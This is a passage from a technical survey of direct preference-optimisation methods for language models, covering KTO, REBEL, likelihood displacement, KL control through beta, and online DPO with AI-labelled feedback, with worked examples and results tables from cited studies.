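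Let r be a response's log-ratio and z₀ the baseline. With the default weights, the loss is

- 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good response
- 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one.

The baseline z₀ represents the reverse KL, an average log-ratio. If z₀ is 3 and β is 0.1, a good response with a log-ratio of 8 has a loss of 0.38. If training merely raises the log-ratios of all responses, z₀ rises too and the loss on good responses doesn't fall.

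Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from each small batch:

1. Shift the responses by one place, so that each prompt has a response written for another prompt.
2. Average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs.
3. Replace a negative average with zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative.
4. Use the result as z₀ for the whole batch, without passing gradients through it.

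They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. It needs an extra forward pass, but no generation.

KTO also gives surprising labels less weight than DPO does. Its weight on a response is βσ(u)σ(−u), with u = β(r − z₀), which is highest when the log-ratio equals the baseline. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.025 at the baseline and 0.0045 when the log-ratio is 30 above or below it. DPO gives a weight of 0.095 to a pair with a margin of −30. KTO therefore gives little weight to a good response that the policy has made very unlikely. This helps if the label is a mistake, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it can also keep the policy from learning hard examples that it needs.

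A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% when trained with DPO and 39.0% before either. For KTO, each preference pair was split into one good and one bad response. KTO still scored 50.0% with only one response from each pair, and 49.5% without the baseline in its loss. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, KTO and DPO were less than a point apart.

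The GSM8K gap is large, but DPO had barely improved on the starting model. The researchers also generally used DPO's default learning rate for every method instead of tuning each one. Better tuning might narrow or widen the gap, since they found that KTO works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. They conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. *Humanline* (2025) also splits pairs for KTO and doubles KTO's batch size, so that both methods take the same number of steps on the same data.

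### Regressing the margin on a reward gap

When a reward model supplies the labels, it also gives the size of the gap between two responses, which a preference label discards. REBEL uses this gap in repeated rounds:

1. Sample a response y from the current policy and a second response y′ from either the current policy or a stored dataset.
2. Score both with the reward function.
3. Minimise (βh − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))², with h measured against the policy at the start of the round.
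4. Start the next round from the new policy, which also becomes the reference.

The loss is zero when h equals the reward gap divided by β. The optimal policy in DPO's derivation has the same margin, but REBEL reaches it without assuming that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.1, the target is 2 for a reward gap of 0.2 and 30 for a gap of 3. If all the labels for each pair agree, IPO's target is 5 in both cases, while DPO keeps increasing both margins without limit.

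Reward distillation uses the same squared loss on a fixed dataset with a fixed reference policy. Fisch and colleagues score all the responses once before training, so each update takes about as much compute as in DPO. They prove that the loss has the same optimum as the RLHF objective if the dataset is diverse enough. In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data was unbiased, and better than DPO and IPO when it was biased. The strongest version used several plausible reward models and optimised for the worst case among them.

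Regression makes the scale of the reward model matter. Doubling every score leaves a labeller's choices unchanged but doubles every regression target, which has the same effect as halving β. A mistakenly high score also produces a large target for the margin.

A loss can use the reward gap without having a finite target. According to *AMaPO*, DPO with an offset (ODPO) uses the gap as a separate margin requirement for each pair. Subtracting the gap inside DPO's sigmoid gives −log σ(βh − gap). A pair with a larger gap then needs a larger h to reach the same loss, but the loss still keeps falling as h grows. ML-RDPO, one of the methods in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), instead adds a squared regression term to the DPO loss. The sum is minimised at a finite h even if every label agrees. With a reward gap of 1 and equal weight on DPO's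 loss and half the squared error, the best value of βh is about 1.23.

Viano and colleagues also prove that accurate ratings can reduce the amount of data needed. Known guarantees for learning from labels alone worsen exponentially with the range of rewards, but theirs do not. Ratings help because they give the reward gap directly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, gaps of 5 and 7 give win rates of 99.3% and 99.9%, which take thousands of labels to tell apart.

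### Whether the choice of loss matters

In 2024, Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with DPO, IPO, SLiC and three other convex losses over a range of β, and evaluated them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Models trained with the different losses reached similar peak quality at similar distances from the reference policy, but at different values of β. Tang and colleagues found that choosing β well mattered more than choosing the loss.

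Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Every method started from a supervised fine-tuned model and used the same fixed pairs. In most setups, the researchers tried at least six values of β and several learning rates for each loss. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each response's score up or down separately. Of the pairwise losses, SimPO and ORPO use no reference policy.

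For a 3-billion-parameter model, the table gives win rates against reference summaries. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it gives win rates on ArenaHard, where a language model judges responses to difficult user requests. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Summaries, 3B | ArenaHard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 35.6% | 2.6% | 24.0% |
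| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO and ORPO | 90.2–91.6% | 20.9–21.5% | 31.5–32.8% |
| Four pointwise losses | 87.2–92.6% | 13.5–17.3% | 30.8–31.0% |

DPO and IPO perform almost identically here, even though they behave differently when one response always wins. The best β for IPO was 2 to 10 times smaller than for DPO in all six setups tested, as Tang and colleagues predicted. Using the same β for both losses would have held the IPO model closer to the reference policy, which could have looked like a difference in quality between the losses.

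Pairwise losses did better than pointwise ones on ArenaHard and on mathematics with the larger model, but not on the easier summarisation task. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt, even when the responses are already in the right order. They support this with experiments on tiny networks, so it remains a hypothesis for language models. The eight losses they compared did not include SLiC or KTO. KTO also trains on individual responses, but it differs from the losses they tested because it uses a shared baseline. The researchers caution that their conclusions may not apply to online training.

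Models with similar scores can still differ internally. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations) to separate preferred from rejected responses. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, DPO and ORPO made this separation harder than in the base models, while SimPO and PPO did not make it easier.

Adding information to the loss, such as ratings, may help more than changing its form. Viano and colleagues compared losses on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, measuring win rates against each starting model. Their two best methods, which combine preference labels with ratings, beat DPO, IPO and SimPO on average. They also beat reward distillation, which uses only the ratings. Viano and colleagues tuned the weight on the ratings for one model and kept it for the other two, so the advantage did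 not depend on tuning it for each model.

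## How tightly the reference policy holds the update

The DPO loss compares the policy with π_ref only on the two responses in each pair. The reverse KL in the objective from which DPO is derived averages the log-ratio over all the responses the policy can generate, weighted by their probability under the policy. A policy trained with DPO can therefore have the right margin on every pair while giving most of its probability to responses that appear in no pair. IPO and SLiC have the same limitation.

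### Different policies with the same loss

The three-response example has β = 1, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward of 1 for B alone. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model but compare only A and B, any policy with a margin of 1 minimises the loss, including all four policies in this table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL (nats) | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
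| Optimum of the RLHF objective | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| One DPO step with separate logits | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Optimum with a penalty on A and B only | 0.184 | 0.300 | 0.516 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Mostly C | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.974 | 1.45 | −1.44 |

The last policy produces C, which nobody has ranked, 97% of the time. Its loss equals the optimum's, but it scores far below the untrained reference policy's 0.30. The reverse KL can't exceed 1.61 here, because π_ref produces C fairly often. If π_ref gave C a probability of one in a million, a policy that always produced C would have a reverse KL of 13.8.

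The third row comes from a result in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026), which proves that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty sums π·log(π/π_ref) over only the responses in the dataset. C then adds nothing to the penalty and receives more than half of the probability, despite its reward of 0. So although DPO's derivation starts from the full reverse KL, the loss doesn't enforce it.

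Gradient descent may not find one of the bad policies. With separate logits, C stays at about 0.200, but in a neural network an update on A and B can also move C through the shared weights. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on a preferred sequence and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

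In the last row of the table, nearly every response sampled from the policy is C, with a log-ratio of 1.58, so a handful of samples shows the drift without any labels. Useful preference pairs are rarer. About 95% of the pairs sampled from this policy contain the same response twice and produce no gradient. The other 5% contain two different responses, and 99% of those include C. If a labeller prefers B to C, the pair has a margin of −4.5 and a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, so it produces a strong correction. Language models seldom repeat a long response word for word, but they often produce two responses with the same flaw, and comparing those gives no information about the flaw.

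### Global and local coverage

Coverage describes how well the training responses include those that a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to separate what DPO and two-stage RLHF can guarantee. They assume that the responses in the dataset came from π_ref, and define two conditions:

- Global coverage: π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant C_glo, for every prompt, every response and every possible policy π.
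- Local coverage: the same ratio is at most a constant C_ε, but only for policies whose reverse KL from π_ref is at most ε.

Global coverage is a very strong requirement because it includes policies that always give a response π_ref almost never gives. With 50,000^200 possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 50,000^(−200) or less, so C_glo is at least 50,000^200 if the policy is unrestricted. Local coverage excludes policies too far from π_ref, so C_ε is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller.

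Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, even when it has learned the rewards in the data almost perfectly. Their proof uses three responses. Suppose that the implicit rewards of the first two are both too low by a small error e. Each is then less likely than under the optimal policy by a factor of exp(−e/β). The third response gets the remaining probability, which is almost 10% when e = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Because π_ref never produces that response, the reverse KL is infinite. A similar construction shows that IPO can fail, even when the policy minimises the expected IPO loss exactly.

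Two-stage RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. Moving away from π_ref can then raise the expected score by at most 2R. The optimal policy's KL penalty can't exceed that gain, because otherwise π_ref would do better on the objective, so its reverse KL is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues use this bound to show that local coverage is enough for RLHF. The RLHF policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to C_ε times the reward model's typical error. The matching guarantee for DPO has C_glo in place of C_ε.

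The bound depends on limited scores and a penalty on the policy's own responses. If a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, RLHF would fail on the same example. Engineers often clip or normalise scores, so it is reasonable to assume they are limited. But the bound is loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, it allows a reverse KL of 100 nats. It also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the optimum, which PPO may not do.

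The result for DPO is a worst case too. It shows that a policy can fit the data well and still be terrible, but not that training will reach such a policy. Language models also give every response a nonzero probability, so in practice the KL is large rather than infinite.

### HyPO: stored pairs and fresh samples

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO. Each update has four steps:

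1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of stored preference pairs.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy, without labelling them.
3. Compute each new response's log-ratio and use it as a cost in a policy gradient, which makes responses with a high log-ratio less likely.
4. Update the weights with the DPO gradient plus λ times the gradient from step 3.

If λ is very small, the policy that minimises HyPO's loss in the three-response example is the one closest to π_ref among those with a margin of 1. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.297, 0.483 and 0.220, and scores 0.39. This is just below the optimum's 0.42 because neither the pairs nor the penalty contains information about C's reward.

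The main experiment trained Pythia models on Reddit summarisation with β = 0.05, λ = 0.0001 and three random seeds. Win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO moved the larger model at least 1.3 nats per token away from the reference policy despite its nominal KL penalty. HyPO cut the KL by 29% to 40% and improved the summaries, but training took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO.

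In a second experiment, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to user instructions, the length-corrected win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. HyPO also penalised length in this experiment, so the gain may not come from the KL term alone.

HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the summarisation task, so controlling the reverse KL appears to close only part of the gap with PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, which would fit the evidence that implicit rewards are less accurate on new responses.

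### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the training loss improves. The log-probability of rejected responses usually falls further, and the probability that both lose goes to other responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same decline on test data, so it isn't confined to the training pairs.

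*ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that DPO and several variants finished with almost the same implicit reward margin, about 27, but with different rewards for the preferred responses. The margin alone therefore doesn't show how the likelihood of the preferred responses changed. Under standard DPO, their reward rose early in training and then fell back to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses reached −25. A positive implicit reward means that the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference policy, so the fall was not displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense.

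Displacement can occur even with one prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues trained three models to agree or disagree with a statement, using one preference pair per run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama 3 8B lost nearly all of its probability for "Yes" when trained to prefer it to "No", but variants such as "yes" took its place. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

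They explain this using the vectors that a model uses to score tokens. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and tokens differ only along a scale of agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the update moves the state towards agreement. The logit of "Never" falls by 2 units, "No" falls by 1 and "Yes" rises by 1. The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown, but "Yes" has gained the most.

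For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, displacement increased with the group's score, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

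Pipano and colleagues give a different reason to expect a decline, based on the objective that penalises only responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any response in it, every policy that maximises this objective gives each response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. If C also had a reward of 1 in the three-response example, B's probability would drop from 0.300 to 0.110 and C's would rise to 0.822. This result describes the policies that the loss permits, whereas Razin and colleagues describe how gradient descent moves the weights.

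### When displacement makes a model less safe

Razin and colleagues also tried to make instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and used a judge model to label refusals as better. A reward model ranked the pair when both responses were refusals or neither was. They then trained each model separately with DPO.

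On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test requests. In over 70% of the training pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the training compared one acceptable answer with another. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, also reduced refusals.

This matters for online RLHF, where both responses often come from the same policy and may be very similar. However, Razin and colleagues sampled and labelled the responses only once. An online system would sample the harmful answers more often as they became more common, and the labeller could then reject them. The experiment shows that one round of on-policy pairs can do damage, but not whether later rounds would repair it.

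Displacement may also explain some drops in mathematics performance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning. These problems have few correct responses, so when a correct response loses probability, that probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

### When a fall in likelihood helps

A lower probability for the preferred response is desirable if a better response takes its place. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the other two. Suppose that their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, that π_ref gives each a probability of one third, and that labellers compare only the first two. (The printed example has the rewards in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) The comparisons show that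 moving along the line from the first response to the second adds 4.5 to the reward, which implies that the third is better still. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The probability of the preferred response falls from one third to 0.011 because nearly all of the probability moves to the better third response.

One simulation used 100 responses, each described by 16 features, with preference pairs drawn from 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In another simulation, the responses shared no features, so the comparisons gave no information about unseen responses. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, whose rewards were random.

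Razin and colleagues' explanation is compatible with this. In both cases, an update moves probability in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. The result is good if quality keeps rising in that direction, but bad if the direction leads from "Never" through "No" to "Yes".

Some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is also unavoidable when π_ref comes from fine-tuning on those responses, a common setup. The responses then resemble samples from π_ref, so their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL, and the KL can't be negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell once the decline went too far. The argument that some decline is unavoidable is weaker when π_ref generates both responses. The average log-ratio over all of its samples still can't be positive, but the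 preferred responses can become more likely if the likelihood of the rejected ones falls far enough.

### Remedies for displacement

A common remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term, −log π_θ(y_w|x), to the DPO loss, which increases as the preferred response's probability falls. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than adding the term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

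The added term can also be too strict. In the three-response example, even a very small weight on it favours probabilities of 0.380, 0.620 and 0 for A, B and C, because any probability on C leaves less for the responses in the pairs. That policy scores 0.27, slightly worse than the reference policy, and it would be much worse if C were the best response. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes a case in which DPO fails with or without the term, because the data happen to omit the responses needed to rule out a wrong reward function. The paper proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself and so penalises large increases more heavily than KL does.

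In their SquaredPO loss, Pipano and colleagues instead change the implicit reward by dividing each log-ratio by the ratio π_θ/π_ref. A response that becomes half as likely then has an implicit reward of −1.39β, compared with −0.69β in DPO, so the loss resists further falls. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on summarisation. The formula also limits gains, since the implicit reward peaks at a log-ratio of 1 and then declines. A 200-token response reaches that point when each token becomes just 0.5% more likely.

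Another option is to move the reference policy during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), doing so reduced the probability of unseen sequences in a small test problem.

### How β changes the measured KL

The weight β affects how far the policy moves, but it doesn't set a KL limit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. Lower values generally led to a higher KL, and win rates first rose and then fell as the KL increased. Many runs with a low β performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. At the same β, the KL depended on the model and the loss. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO, as expected from its lower target margin at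 the same β.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. The table shows the models' length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, and how often the trained Mistral model gave a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one in held-out pairs.

| β | Mistral score | Tülu 2 score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly |
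|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text | 70.4% |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1, but halving that value made both models worse. The Mistral model's ranking accuracy on stored pairs kept improving as its responses deteriorated, so this metric could not be used to detect the decline. Liu and colleagues also found that a lower β caused extreme probability changes for more tokens, which may explain the degenerate text.

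A very small β can also keep the policy close to π_ref. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The KL rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but the policy barely moved at the smallest values of β. Each pair starts with a weight of β/2, so lowering β shrinks the steps.

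Kruzhilov models training as stopping once a pair's weight βσ(−βh) falls below a tolerance τ. The margin at that point is

h = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the weight is too small from the start. With τ = 0.0006, close to the value fitted to these runs, the formula gives margins of about 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. The margin peaks near β = 0.003, well below the usual range, so within that range a larger β should still mean less movement. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as AdamW, hide the effect until β is very small.

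The loss is an equally poor guide to how far the policy has moved from the reference, because it depends only on the product of β and the margin h. Halving β and doubling the margin leaves the loss unchanged. Kruzhilov trained one model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had about three times the KL of the other, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates differed by about 14 percentage points. Measuring how far a policy has moved therefore requires sampling responses from it and averaging their log-ratios.

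## Sampling, labelling and updating in the online loop

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the stored dataset with a loop that produces new preference pairs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe a basic version:

1. Draw a prompt x.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Have the labeller choose the better one. That response becomes y_w and the other becomes y_l.
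4. Compute the margin h against π_ref and take a gradient step on −log σ(βh), treating the pair as fixed data.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

In practice, each step uses a batch of prompts. IPO, SLiC or any other differentiable loss on pairs can replace DPO in step 4.

In the three-response example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two samples are the same response 38% of the time, and an identical pair produces no gradient. They are A and B 30% of the time, A and C 20%, and B and C 12%. One update in favour of B over A changes the probabilities to 0.304, 0.496 and 0.200. The loop then draws B and C 20% of the time, and A and C 12%. As A becomes rarer, more of the comparisons are between B and C, whereas a stored dataset would keep its original proportions.

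Online DPO may still need a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the preference pair. This version replaces only the policy update in two-stage RLHF, so an engineer still has to fit a reward model first, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

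### Why gradients stop at the samples

A change in the weights affects the average online loss by changing both the margin on each pair and which responses the policy samples. In offline DPO only the margins change, because the pairs are fixed. The policy gradient in PPO comes from the sampling, because the score of a given response doesn't depend on the weights. In online DPO the weights affect both, but Guo and colleagues differentiate only the loss on the pair, treating the sampled responses and the label as constants (a stop-gradient).

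Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, derive the part that this leaves out. If L is the loss on a pair, the full gradient of the average loss has an additional term:

E[L·(∇log π_θ(y_w|x) + ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

Gradient descent on this term makes pairs with an above-average loss rarer and pairs with a below-average loss more common. When training starts from π_ref, every pair has a loss of 0.693, so the term averages to zero until the losses begin to differ.

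Ding and colleagues expect the term to encourage varied responses. This is plausible, because two identical responses always have a loss of 0.693, whereas a pair that the policy has learned to rank has a lower loss. However, pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the highest losses. The term would make the policy produce fewer of these pairs, from which it has the most to learn. A policy could reduce its average loss this way without writing better responses, so dropping the term may be beneficial as well as simpler.

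In experiments with a 500-million-parameter model, Ding and colleagues multiplied the extra terms by a coefficient, which worked best at 0.2 or 0.3. When the policy labelled its own new responses, coefficients above 0.4 could make training unstable. Their methods beat offline DPO, but the two best also trained on fresh responses, so it is unclear how much the extra gradient contributed.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that the expected gradient of online IPO equals a self-play update. In this update, the policy learns to beat a copy of itself while a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy.

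### Choosing a labeller

People are usually too slow to label responses during training. Guo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, which required about 256,000 samples. Online systems therefore mostly use automatic labellers.

A reward model scores each response in a single forward pass, so it can easily rank many of them. But its scores become less reliable as the policy changes, and it can have systematic biases. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and the responses grew longer during training because the reward model favoured length. The researchers adjusted for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

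A language model can act as a judge without training on preference labels. Guo and colleagues show the judge a prompt and two responses, then read the probabilities that its next token is "1" or "2". They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the results, because judges tend to favour one position. Their judge agreed with human labels on 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task.

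An engineer can change what a language-model judge rewards by editing its instructions, whereas changing a reward model normally takes new labels and more training. When Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer helpful and very short answers, the trained model's average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings of quality fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still slightly above the 3.19 of the model before preference training.

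The form of the question also affects accuracy. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on scoring each response separately and on choosing between two. Scoring agreed with human preferences more often than choosing for every model and task with usable results. On summaries, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people 79% of the time when scoring and 73% when choosing, although the gap was under one percentage point for some smaller models.

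The policy can also label its own responses. One method is to prompt it as a judge, so the judge is no larger or more capable than the policy. Ding and colleagues instead use the policy's implicit reward, under which one response beats another with probability σ(βh), and mix this probability with one estimated from stored labels. If the policy supplied every label this way, the ordinary DPO gradient would average to zero because the policy would be trained towards win probabilities it already has, so the stored labels have to provide the outside information.

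Ding and colleagues tested this mixture on Llama 3 8B, with fresh samples making up at most 30% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the self-labelling model's responses to the preferred responses in the dataset 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for offline DPO and 47.2% when a reward model labelled the fresh samples. Because most of the training data was stored, the experiment is weak evidence of how a policy would perform if it relied on its own labels throughout.

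For mathematics, an automatic checker can compare a response's final answer with a known solution. The checker that Lanchantin and colleagues used treats 2/4 and 0.5 as equal. It can't assess proofs, so they removed proof questions from the training data. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option without useful reasoning. Checking takes little compute and is hard to exploit through style or length, but a response with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer still counts as correct.

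### From several responses to a pair

If the policy generates two responses per prompt, the labeller's choice determines which is preferred and which is rejected. If it generates more than two, the system needs a rule for selecting which ones to compare.

When a reward model scores the responses, a common rule is to pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that sampling four responses instead of two roughly doubled the score gap within a pair. This is close to the increase expected by chance, since the average gap between the best and worst of four normally distributed scores is 1.8 times the average gap between two. A larger gap makes the label more likely to be correct.

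In those experiments, selecting from four responses gave the same win rate with half as many updates, even after the researchers halved the learning rate. However, the policy ended up further from the reference policy. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also favours those that the reward model has scored too high or too low, and this problem grows with the number of samples.

An answer checker only marks responses right or wrong, so it can't pick out the best and worst. Lanchantin and colleagues instead pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They also tried averaging the loss over every such pair, which means 15 pairs if three of eight responses are correct, but saw no substantial improvement.

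If all the responses to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, the system has no pair to train on and skips the prompt. With eight responses per prompt, the chance of this is less than 1% if the policy's success rate on the problem is 50%, but 43% if the success rate is 90%, and 92% if it is 99%. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped about half of their mathematics prompts in each batch. These prompts also give GRPO no training signal, because every response has an advantage of zero.

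Reward models rarely give exact ties, so they produce a preference pair even when all the responses are almost equally good. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the average online DPO gradient for a prompt must be small if the win probabilities of its response pairs barely vary. A labeller that always picks the higher score turns near-ties into certain wins, so the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be small for these prompts.

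The selection rule can also change which policy DPO converges to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO optimum depends on how often each pair occurs, even with unlimited data. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that independent samples can give an unbiased estimate of the gradient direction that raises expected quality, but selecting pairs from a pool biases the estimate, though it may still be useful.

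### The first large test of online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, with labels from PaLM 2-L, a much larger model in the same family. They called the method online AI feedback (OAIF). The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones. The offline runs started from the same fine-tuned model but used existing datasets with human labels.

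Three human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the average score decided each comparison.

| Task | Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Average scores, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Summaries | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
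| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, two-stage RLHF with human labels 6%, and two-stage RLHF with AI labels 3%. The other 26% were ties. Online DPO produced longer summaries, which raters often favour, but it also scored higher than the other methods among summaries of similar length.

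Offline DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising. The human evaluation used the best checkpoints from both methods, so offline DPO's late decline doesn't explain the results in the table.

The comparison between online and offline training has a serious confound. The offline runs used older human labels, while the online runs used judgements from PaLM 2-L, a much larger model. The difference in their results therefore combines the benefit of fresh responses with the effect of a different labeller. Using PaLM 2-L to relabel the stored pairs for the offline runs would have made the test cleaner.

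Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with smaller models as labellers, which shows how much the labeller matters. The table gives online DPO's win rates on summaries, as evaluated by Gemini Pro, another Google model.

| Judge during training | Against the fine-tuned model | Against offline DPO | Against two-stage RLHF with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
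| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

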